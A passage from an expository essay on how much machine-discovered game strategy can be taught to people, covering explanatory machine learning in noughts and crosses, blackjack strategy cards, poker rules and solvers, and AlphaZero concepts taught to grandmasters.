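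Both tasks have the same structure as the top-heavy monkey game, so one formula worked for all three, with only the words changed. Becker and colleagues expect that chess would need new concepts as well as new words.

### Ultra-strong learning

In 1988 Donald Michie, whose theory of advice led to the ordered goals for chess endgames, proposed three grades of machine learning that can be used to judge all of this work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes them. A weak learner improves with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is only a weak learner by this standard.

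Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018, with a task in which people had to classify examples. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then turned to games and asked whether a correct explanation can also do harm. They define its effect as

explanatory effect = accuracy after examples and explanation − accuracy after examples alone.

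An explanation is harmful if this difference is negative. The difference is the numerator of gap closed, except that the comparison is stricter because the control group also studies examples.

Ai and colleagues used a program that learns logical rules from examples. It learned how to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), using the concept of a pair, two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It found three rules:

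- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make one pair, which your opponent has to block, in such a way that you can make two pairs on your next turn.

In three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the middle-school pupils in one trial couldn't take in so much information. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have identical logic, but few people notice.

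Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine examples with the right answers, and then chose moves in rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15. All of them learned what a pair is, and half also saw the rules, in words and highlighted on the board, while studying the examples. The main comparison covers 58 online participants with average scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

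Readers of the explanations did better than the others in positions with a win in two moves (p = .028). The groups did not differ in positions with a win in one. In positions with a win in three, the readers did worse after reading the explanation than before (p = .005), although the rule they had read was correct.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window, meaning that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and makes the task easier. The idea goes back to Michie, who, according to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), wrote of a "human window" set by the brain's limits on calculation and memory.

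The limit on learning is a limit on the number of rules a person can choose between. Ai and colleagues assume that a learner builds a rule from *n* clauses. Each clause follows one of *m* templates with up to *j* conditions, and each slot in it holds one of *p* basic concepts. The number of possible rules is then

*m*^*n* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*).

The Island Game has four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per clause, so each clause has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms and takes five bits. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online participants could handle two clauses (10 bits) and a group of students four (20 bits). The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, or 35 bits.

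The difficulty of applying a rule is measured by the total number of symbols a person would have to process while working it out. A board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. This total is compared with the total for solving the position using only the legal moves and the definition of a win.

| Position | Simple enough to learn? | Easier than looking ahead? | Effect of the explanation |
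|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Yes | No | None found |
| Win in two moves | Yes | Yes | Beneficial |
| Win in three moves | No | Yes | Harmful |

Counting pairs makes it easier to find a win in two moves because the player does not have to imagine the opponent's replies. The rule for a win in one move describes what anyone would do anyway. Readers of the longest rule probably remembered only part of it and were misled by that part. In the kitchen game, one correct tip about the sous-chef misled players in a similar way.

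The window fits all three results but is not yet proven. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people can handle from one trial, then used that limit to explain the same trial's results. The positions also differ in difficulty, so the rule's length may not be the only reason for the harm. A replication with students was too small to settle this, with seven who read the explanations and two who didn't.

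The limit on learning is probably less strict when players can see the advice as they play. Island Game players had to remember the explanations during the final test, whereas players of the monkey game could always look at the flowchart. A page of advice beside the chessboard doesn't have to be memorized, but it is still useless if applying it takes more work than finding a move without it.

A teacher can also divide a long rule into lessons. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai and Langer (2022) report that lesson order affects how well people understand the lessons, and that an explanation in one lesson can help with the next. People who learned concepts of increasing complexity rediscovered a divide-and-conquer method of sorting, which splits a problem into smaller ones.

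### Explanations by language models

In the earlier experiments, experts had to write templates to turn the rules into English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, gave this job to language models. The task was to find the faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the suspect parts into equal groups. With eight suspect parts, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields 0.54 bits on average. The learning program found this strategy, two language models described its code, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Other models rated the explanations, and experts then selected from those rated highly and checked them for errors.

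Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied only examples, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. They then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and ordered lists of numbers. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task, so the models' explanations failed Michie's test.

Among the 56 people who had done well at the start, those who read the expert's explanations chose better tests in circuits than both other groups. The models' explanations gave no such advantage. Ai and colleagues looked at this subgroup only after the planned analysis had found nothing, so the result needs to be repeated, but it fits the cognitive window. The expert explained the final step of the strategy in 38 words that amount to choosing the test whose smaller group is largest. The models' version of the same idea takes about 320 words and uses four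 named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

The models that acted as judges still preferred the long explanations. They also gave scores of 6, 8 and 9 to one that contained a fundamental error. The study's language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations. *Rule2Text* (2025), which uses language models to put logical rules from databases into prose, reports promising agreement between human and machine ratings. Such ratings can show that an explanation is accurate and clear, but not that anyone performs better after reading it.

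Replacing human readers with a language model can be just as misleading. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI. With ordinary machine explanations, a language model was right 76% of the time, while people did little better than chance. Training the explanations on a model of how people decide raised human accuracy to 64%.

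## Strategy cards for blackjack and written rules for poker

In blackjack, a computer can calculate how much a player loses on average by following any given set of rules. Researchers can therefore compare short and long advice without the readers' mistakes that complicated the flowchart experiments.

The player makes a bet, receives two cards and tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Picture cards count as 10 and an ace as 1 or 11. After seeing one of the dealer's cards, the player can stand, draw another card, double the bet and take exactly one more card, or split two equal cards into separate hands with a bet on each. The dealer must draw on 16 or less and stand on 17 or more. A player who goes over 21 loses at once, even if the dealer then goes over too.

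### The first strategy card

Roger Baldwin and three fellow US Army soldiers published the first accurate blackjack strategy in *The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack* in 1956. They spent eight months calculating it on army desk calculators, according to GGB News' *Blackjack Groundbreaker Baldwin Dies*.

Ford (2009), in *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"*, gives the equation they used to decide between drawing and standing. Let *T* be the dealer's final total and *J* the player's total after one more card. A player who stands on less than 17 can win only if the dealer goes over, and the equation then reduces to

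value of drawing − value of standing = 2P(*T* < *J* ≤ 21) + P(*T* = *J* ≤ 21) − 2P(*T* > 21) P(*J* > 21).

The first two terms are the gain from beating or tying a dealer who doesn't go over. The last is the loss from going over when the dealer would have done so too. Suppose the player has 16 and the dealer will go over 40% of the time. Eight of the 13 ranks put the player over, so the last term is 2 × .40 × 8/13, or .49. The other two add up to at most 2 × .60 × 5/13, or .46, even if every successful draw beats the dealer, so the player should stand.

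Baldwin and colleagues concluded that a player with no ace counted as 11 should stand on 13 or more when the dealer shows a 2 or 3, on 12 or more against a 4, 5 or 6, and on 17 or more against a 7 or higher. Standing on 12 contradicted the earlier literature. They also worked out when to double and split. The mathematician Edward Thorp read the article before a trip to Las Vegas in 1958 and, according to UC Irvine Libraries' *a winning hand*, condensed its main points onto a card that fit in his palm.

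### Value against length

The modern version of this strategy, called basic strategy, leaves the casino an advantage of about 0.5% of each bet in a typical game, according to Easy Vegas' *Blackjack Strategy*. Basic strategy covers about 400 combinations of the player's hand and the dealer's visible card. With up to four possible actions for each combination, the complete table takes at most about 800 bits.

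Michael Shackleford, a gambling mathematician known as the Wizard of Odds, designed two shorter versions because few players were willing to memorize the table. Easy Vegas words the first as six rules. A hand is "soft" if it has an ace that counts as 11, and "hard" otherwise.

1. Stand on a hard 12 to 16 if the dealer shows 2 to 6.
2. Stand on any hard total of 17 or more.
3. Double with 10 or 11 if the dealer shows 2 to 9.
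4. Split eights, nines and aces.
5. Stand on soft totals of 18 or more.
6. In all other cases, draw.

*Basic Blackjack Table* puts the cost of this strategy at 0.53 percentage points compared with the full table. The second version, explained in *Wizard of Odds Michael Shackleford's Blackjack* (Shackleford, 2024), costs only 0.14 points. It sorts the player's hands into ten kinds and the dealer's cards into two, low (2 to 6) and high (7 to ace), which makes 20 cells. Most of the ten dealer cards can share a column because the dealer goes over 36 to 44% of the time with a low card and only about 25% of the time with a high one. This chart comes to about nine rules when written as tersely as the six rules.

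The table below compares these strategies with two one-line rules. Its lengths for written rules are estimates, at one bit per character. In the last column, the unaided reader is Shackleford's average player, who loses 2 points through errors.

| Advice | Length in bits | Casino's advantage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the dealer | 30 | 5.7% | −160% |
| Never risk going over 21 | 30 | 3.9% | −70% |
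| Six rules | 180 | 1.0% | 74% |
| Nine rules (20 cells) | 250 | 0.6% | 93% |
| Complete table (400 cells) | 800 | 0.5% | 100% |

Tunica Travel's *Mimic the Dealer Not a Viable Blackjack Strategy* explains the first figure. If the player follows the dealer's rules, both go over 21 in about 8% of hands, and the casino wins all of these. The player recovers about 2.3 percentage points because an ace with a ten-card, called a blackjack, pays 3 to 2.

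The figure for never busting comes from *How bad of a Blackjack strategy is "never bust"?*, an online forum discussion. It probably assumes that the player doubles and splits correctly, so a reader who knows only this rule would do worse. If the figure does assume this, refusing to draw on a hard 12 or more loses about 3.4 points by itself, nearly all of them when the dealer shows a high card.

Both one-line rules would make the average player play worse. "Never risk going over 21" is easy to remember and sounds prudent, but ordinary players already know they sometimes have to take that risk. Very short advice can therefore replace a reader's better judgement with a cruder rule.

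Going from the second one-line rule to the six rules adds about 1.9 points per 100 bits. The next three rules add 0.56 points per 100 bits, or 0.13 points per rule. Returns fall steeply after about nine rules, and the rest of the table adds only 0.025 points per 100 bits.

The remaining cells add little because each one seldom applies. A pair of twos against a dealer's seven, for example, comes up about once in 2,200 deals, so even a mistake that costs a fifth of the bet raises the casino's average advantage by less than 0.01 percentage points. At 60 hands an hour, the difference between the nine rules and the full table amounts to one bet every 12 hours.

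Differences in casino rules change the odds by more than that. The Daily Herald gives a house advantage of 0.43% for a common six-deck game and 0.67% for an eight-deck game in which the dealer also draws on a soft 17. Some casinos pay only 6 to 5 for a blackjack, which costs the player 1.35 percentage points according to Shackleford. "Play only where a blackjack pays 3 to 2" is advice about which game to join, not how to play the cards, and it is therefore worth almost ten times as much as the last 380 cells of the strategy table.

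All of these figures assume that the player follows the strategy without mistakes. Shackleford's case for a short version also depends on the player having to memorize it. Easy Vegas notes that casinos let players keep a printed strategy at the table as long as it doesn't slow down the game, so a player who doesn't mind looking things up can use all 400 cells.

### What the table leaves out

Manson, a statistician at the University of Idaho, also calls basic strategy a "zero memory strategy", because the player can ignore cards from earlier hands. But those cards affect the odds. Thorp, in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One*, calculated that a perfect player loses 0.21% on average with a full deck, gains 3.29% when all the fives are gone, and loses 2.72% when all the aces are gone.

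Thorp counted about 34 million different sets of cards that can remain in a single deck. Storing an 800-bit table for each would take about 27 billion bits, so nobody can carry the complete strategy on a card. *Finding Blackjack's Optimal Strategy in Real-time and Player's Expected Win* (Solowiej, 2004) describes a computer program that doesn't need to store the tables because it works out the best play for whatever cards are left.

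A player can still get much of the benefit with one more instruction: bet the minimum until all the fives have been dealt, then bet heavily and switch to a second strategy table. If the fives are gone in 5% of deals and the player then bets 100 times the minimum, the player would win about 2.7% of all the money bet, by Thorp's figures. Thorp also found a better method that tracks the proportion of tens and gives the player an advantage almost half the time.

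These instructions make the advice only slightly longer but much harder to follow, because the reader has to watch every card on the table and keep an accurate count while playing. *Optimal Blackjack Strategy* reports that most casinos now use two or six decks and reshuffle about halfway through to discourage counting. In a talk recorded in the Society of Actuaries' *The Wizard of Odds* (2000), Shackleford estimated that even the best counters have an advantage of only about 1% and warned that they can lose money for a whole month.

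### Why poker needs more text

Unlike a blackjack dealer, a poker opponent can take advantage of the gaps in a short list of rules. Predictability is one of the easiest weaknesses to exploit. If a player bets only with good cards, the opponent will fold whenever the player bets.

*Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) illustrates this with a very small game. Two players each put in 50 cents and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player can check (bet nothing) or bet up to $3 in steps of ten cents. The second can then call (match the bet) or fold. Unless the second player folds, the higher card wins.

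When all cards are equally likely, the first player has the following equilibrium strategy, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone:

| Card | Bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 (9%), $0.60 (27%) or $1.80 (64%) |
| 2 | Nothing (66%), $0.30 (23%) or $0.60 (11%) |
| 3–6 | Nothing |
| 7 | $0.10 |
| 8 | $0.30 |
| 9 | $0.60 |
| 10 | $1.80 |

The player bluffs with the two lowest cards, using the same bet sizes as for the four highest, so the opponent can't tell a bluff from a strong hand. Bluffing this way makes the advice longer, because a fixed choice between betting and checking takes one bit, while a probability to the nearest percentage point takes almost seven. The reader also has to make the choice truly at random.

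In real poker, players face such choices in far more situations. The smallest variant that people play competitively is heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly perfect strategy for it. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, counting equivalent ones only once. The program, called Cepheus, played against itself on 200 computers for 68.5 days. A compressed strategy took up 6 terabytes, and the running totals from which the program learned took almost 11 more. Six terabytes is about 60 billion times the size of the blackjack table, or as much information as 16 billion pages of ordinary English.

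The exploitability of the final strategy is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who used the best possible counter-strategy for 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be confident of finishing ahead.

A few parts of this strategy fit into a sentence. Players had long disagreed about whether the dealer, who acts first, should ever open by calling instead of raising or folding. Cepheus calls only 0.06% of the time, so "raise or fold" is an excellent rule for that decision. A chart of the opening move has 169 cells, one for each type of starting hand, and takes about 270 bits if each cell contains one of three actions. The later rounds account for nearly all of the 6 terabytes.

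### Grouping similar hands

Before 2015, poker programs relied on treating similar hands as identical. Their designers computed a strategy for the resulting smaller game and used it in the real one. By 2012 the largest of these simplified games had 38 billion decision points, about 1/360 as many as the full game.

The average chance of winning is a poor guide to which hands to group together. A middling hand and one that will become either excellent or worthless may win equally often but call for different play. Stronger programs therefore compare each hand's whole range of outcomes. They use the earth mover's distance, which treats each range as a pile of earth and calculates how much earth would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one pile into the other.

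The extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) compares several older programs with Cepheus. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per game. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750, and professionals commonly aim to win 50 from weaker opponents.

| Program | Loss to worst-case opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
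| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Grouping did little harm to these programs against Cepheus, which is designed to be unbeatable rather than to exploit its opponent's flaws, but far more against an opponent that exploited their weaknesses. Solving the simplified game in separate pieces let the 2009 program use finer groups than a single calculation could have handled. The extra detail improved its ordinary play but left it more exploitable than the 2007 version.

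The last two older programs, CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011, use the same groups. CFR-BR uses the strategy that loses the least to a worst-case opponent in the real game, while Hyperborean plays as if the simplified game were the real one, so the grouping itself accounts for only about 37 of Hyperborean's 106. A teacher who has to shorten a strategy can likewise reduce the resulting losses by testing the shortened version in the full game.

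### Rules from 100,000 solved games

Even a strategy for grouped hands has billions of entries, so Ganzfried and Yusuf used the ten-card game to look for rules a person could remember. They generated 100,000 random versions of the game and computed an equilibrium for each. The versions differed in how likely each player was to hold each card, because in real poker the earlier betting makes some hands more likely than others.

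One way to use such a collection is to memorize some solved games and, in a new game, copy the solution to the most similar one. Ganzfried and Yusuf found that a fairly small share of the collection was enough for good predictions. But a person would have to compare each new game with all the memorized ones, and might copy the answers without understanding them.

They focused instead on decision trees, which lead to a recommended bet through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained the trees on 64,000 games and tested them on another 16,000. The trees had between 3 and 20 levels of questions. Deeper trees made smaller errors, but each level can double the number of final answers, from at most 16 with four levels to about a million with 20. From a four-level tree, Ganzfried and Yusuf derived two rules for the first player:

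- If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands, check or make a tiny bet.
- If your hand beats 95% of them, and at least 10% of the opponent's possible hands are strong, bet everything.

In the basic game, where all cards are equally likely, the first rule applies to cards 3 to 8 and is nearly right, since the equilibrium bet for these is at most 30 cents. The second rule fits thousands of random games fairly well, but in this one it has a player with a 10 betting all $3, while the equilibrium bet is $1.80.

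The four-level tree also gives one bet size for each answer, so it can't represent a random choice. If it replaced the three possible bets for card 1 with their average of $1.33, the bet would reveal the bluff, because a player never bets that amount with a strong hand. Ganzfried and Yusuf measured how far the trees' bets were from the equilibrium bets and left exploitability for later work. They expected that predicting the strategy for all ten cards together would almost certainly do better on exploitability, although the trees had smaller errors when they predicted each card separately.

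### A one-line rule for calling

Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, studied how often to call a bet. Strong players often start from the minimum defence frequency. If the opponent bets *b* into a pot of *P*, a bluff wins *P* when the other player folds and loses *b* when that player calls. The bluffer breaks even if the other player calls with probability

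MDF = *P* / (*P* + *b*).

Against a bet the size of the pot, this is one half. A player who calls less often invites the opponent to bluff with every weak hand. But if the opponent's hands are mostly stronger, calling half the time is too much. The new rule therefore also uses the range advantage (RA), the probability that the bettor has the better hand, with ties counting half:

share of hands to call with = min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25).

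If the opponent bets the pot and has a range advantage of 0.8, the rule recommends calling with 35% of hands instead of 50%. Ganzfried and Chiswick compared several such formulas with the equilibrium calling rate in 100,000 simplified games for each of three bet sizes. The square root of a formula's mean squared error gives its typical error in percentage points.

| Rule | Typical error |
|---|---|
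| MDF alone | 9.3 |
| The new rule | 5.7 |
| The new rule, but call with 1 − RA when RA is above 0.75 | 4.9 |
| A quadratic formula with six coefficients | 3.8 |

Ganzfried and Chiswick report an improvement of more than 60% in squared error, which corresponds to a 39% drop in the typical error. As in blackjack, the first addition to the rule helps most. Some of the remaining error may not be real, because a game can have several equilibria with different calling rates, and their program picked only one. They didn't calculate how much money the rule would save. A player can use the rule only after estimating the range advantage, which means judging all the hands the opponent might have.

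Serious players now study with commercial solvers such as PioSolver, which compute strategies for situations the user enters. Ganzfried and Chiswick note that using a solver takes a lot of time, technical skill and good judgement about how both players reached the situation. The output is still a long table, and the student has to find the patterns in it.

Poker strategy sometimes follows a simple pattern. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2010 that equilibrium strategies for the last betting round of limit hold'em followed one of three general shapes, whatever hands the players were likely to hold. A player who knows the three shapes needs to be told only which one applies and where the cut-offs between actions lie. The shapes also helped computers find equilibria faster, although people had found the shapes themselves by trial and error.

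*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) extends this approach to games whose payoffs or other features vary, using short lists of if-then rules that a person can apply without a solver. The lists for its example games come from mathematical analysis, which may not work in general. Automatically finding short, accurate lists and testing them on people remained future work.

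## AlphaZero's concepts taught to grandmasters

Poker students who work with a solver have to find the patterns in its output themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work for chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched the inner workings of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, for ideas missing from human games. They then taught some of these ideas to four of the world's best players, using positions and moves without any explanation in words.

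### Concepts that already had names

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and the search uses both to decide which lines to explore. The network computes these outputs through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called its activations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether familiar chess concepts can be predicted from these activations. They used concepts that a program can calculate, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. For each concept and layer, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. The sums predicted many of the concepts accurately, although AlphaZero was trained without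 human games.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training. The version after 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version after 16,000. Kramnik's explanation was that the earlier version valued the pieces only crudely. Here, one sentence accounts for a huge difference in strength. Between later versions, Kramnik mainly saw improvement in assessing king safety and which attacks would succeed.

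This method can only find concepts that somebody has named and programmed. For most of these concepts, the predictions stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the concepts explain little of what the later layers do. McGrath and colleagues also looked for groups of related activations without using labels, but they could not explain most of the groups in the later layers.

### Finding a concept before naming it

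Schut and colleagues start with AlphaZero's choices and look in its network for something that could explain them. They represent a concept as a vector *v*, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. The concept's strength in a position is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The layer they used most has 16,384 activations.

For each position, AlphaZero's search yields a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ those after *t* moves of a rejected line. The computer then solves

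minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. If that line brings AlphaZero's rooks into play, for example, the weights might pick out activations that respond to active rooks. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the constraints reverse the inequality. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as printed, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a false optimum.

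Each vector has thousands of weights and each line has only five or ten steps, so many vectors would fit a single pair of lines by chance. The computer therefore adds rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line at later points. It leaves out lines that AlphaZero rated about equally good.

The choice of positions matters too. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) describes 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. The researchers kept 3,974 positions from these games in which the finished program and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. A 75-point lead gives an expected score of only .61 under the Elo formula. The concepts therefore come from the last refinements of a program that was already very strong, whereas Kramnik's one-sentence explanation concerned an early and much larger improvement.

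### The filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors describe something people already know, or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues first test whether a concept can be taught to another network:

1. The computer collects further positions in which the same vector favours AlphaZero's preferred line. These serve as examples of the concept.
2. As the student, it takes the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the examples.
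3. It trains the student on some of the examples to imitate the finished program's move probabilities.
4. It tests the student on the remaining examples and compares it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

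The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from each source through the network. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human ones in 7,857, about 5% fewer. For each concept, the computer then measures how well *v* can be rebuilt from the same number of directions from either source:

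novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

A concept passes if this is positive no matter how many directions the computer uses. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty score measures what occurs in games, which may differ from what people know, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the concepts combine or apply known ones in new ways, and that any description in words will resemble existing concepts. The teachability test checks whether a student network can learn an idea, but a person may not be able to.

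### A queen retreat

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are on the kingside, where the black king's defences are weakened. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture. The grandmaster given this puzzle chose that move, thinking it was the only way to keep the game level.

AlphaZero plays Qc1, which takes the queen back to White's first row. The attack can't break through, and Qc1 is the only move that keeps White's advantage. It lets White regroup on the other side of the board, where the queen can go to c4 and a rook and the bishop can join it. In AlphaZero's main line, White spends the next few moves doing this, then gives up the bishop for a pawn to lure the black queen onto the c-file. A knight move then both attacks a black rook and opens the file for White's rook to attack the queen.

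Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. A player who read only this description wouldn't know when to call off an attack or where to put the queen. The sequence of moves shows both for this position, but the player still has to work out which features of the position made the retreat right.

The examples are also not especially short. AlphaZero's analysis of this puzzle, including two side lines, has 25 moves, or about 125 bits at five bits per move. The position adds about 150 bits. The grandmasters studied four examples for each concept, which at this size carry about 1,100 bits, about as much information as 200 words of ordinary English.

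### What the grandmasters learned

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first spent two hours solving four puzzles per concept. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and two more hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. A player with three concepts had about ten minutes for each puzzle and five for each of AlphaZero's answers. The grandmasters never saw labels for the concepts, although other researchers have given puzzle players keywords for them.

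| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 22% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 10% |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 28% |

(The journal gives the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of six percentage points fits the preprint's 7 of 16.) In the last column, AlphaZero's choice counts as the best possible answer. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

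One of the more successful lessons concerned quiet moves that improve a piece's position while provoking a weakness. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position enough that White can later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

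Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in one of the first puzzles. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster considered a similar advance but rejected it because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluated the rook defending this pawn as badly placed and kept advancing.

The players could often explain AlphaZero's moves once they had seen them. One called the bishop move clever because it provokes the pawn and gives White a target for a later attack. The players could therefore explain a single move fairly easily, but describing what the four puzzles for a concept have in common is much harder. Schut and colleagues admit that this may not be clear even from their examples.

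The researchers tried to narrow down what the new concepts mean by linking them to known concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The concept with the bishop move was linked to "space" and "recapture". But the network contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means. The links are still somewhat informative, because a student network trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones.

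### Doubts about the improvement

The study had no control group for the grandmasters, although Schut and colleagues did compare examples of a concept with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught networks. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the answer tended to be a quiet, surprising move. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible to it because such players always look for unobvious ideas.

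The players also got different puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept each time, a player may easily get a harder set before the lesson. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

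The journal article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. This standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error that large, the average gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

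An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and a correct move with wrong reasoning in the player's notes counted as a mistake. This scoring may have hidden some learning, because after the lesson the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

Agreeing with AlphaZero does not always mean playing better. The researchers did not require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one endgame, AlphaZero exchanged a pair of pawns to force a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent a chance to go wrong, and called the exchange "practically definitely a wrong move". A player who learned to copy such decisions would win fewer games. The study did not test whether the lessons improved the grandmasters' results in actual games, or how long the effect lasted.

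### The case that expertise resists words

These lessons used no words, which fits an old view that expertise depends on recognising many familiar patterns. Chess masters can reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, but they lose most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random, so they must be recognising familiar groups of pieces. In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation of this memory to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Describing 50,000 patterns in ten words each would take 500,000 words, even without instructions on what to do when each one appears.

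The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how, and a stranger working from their description would not do it as well. If chess skill is like this, even a patient and articulate master cannot write it down.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that beginners follow rules but experts see what a situation requires without using rules at all. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers read out about once a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. On this view, an expert who is asked for rules goes back to something like a beginner's knowledge, and the rules leave out what makes the expert good.

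These arguments apply most strongly to beginners. A reader who already knows the patterns only needs to be told which ones matter, just as a trained player can act on the words "Play the Sicilian Defence". Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly for this reason. The grandmasters could learn from four examples only because they had already spent decades studying chess.

Simon and Gilmartin's figure also describes how people store chess skill, not how much information good play requires. A 4,096-byte chess program has less than one bit for each of 50,000 patterns, yet such programs are stronger than grandmasters because they search deeply. This doesn't help human readers much, because they can't search that far and so need the patterns.

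Experts don't consult rules, but rules may still capture what they do. The Ljubljana group's expert only had to explain individual positions, and the explanations yielded ten goals for winning the ending with bishop and knight. However, John Roycroft studied the ending with two bishops against a knight for a year and did not master it. Some expertise can be put into a few sentences, but it is hard to tell in advance how much.

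The grandmaster study cannot settle how much strategic skill short verbal advice can carry, because nobody in it received a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues left explanations out to avoid errors that a method for generating them might introduce. Their results suggest that top players can learn from examples alone, but they don't show that verbal explanations would have failed or added nothing.

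### Go players after AlphaGo

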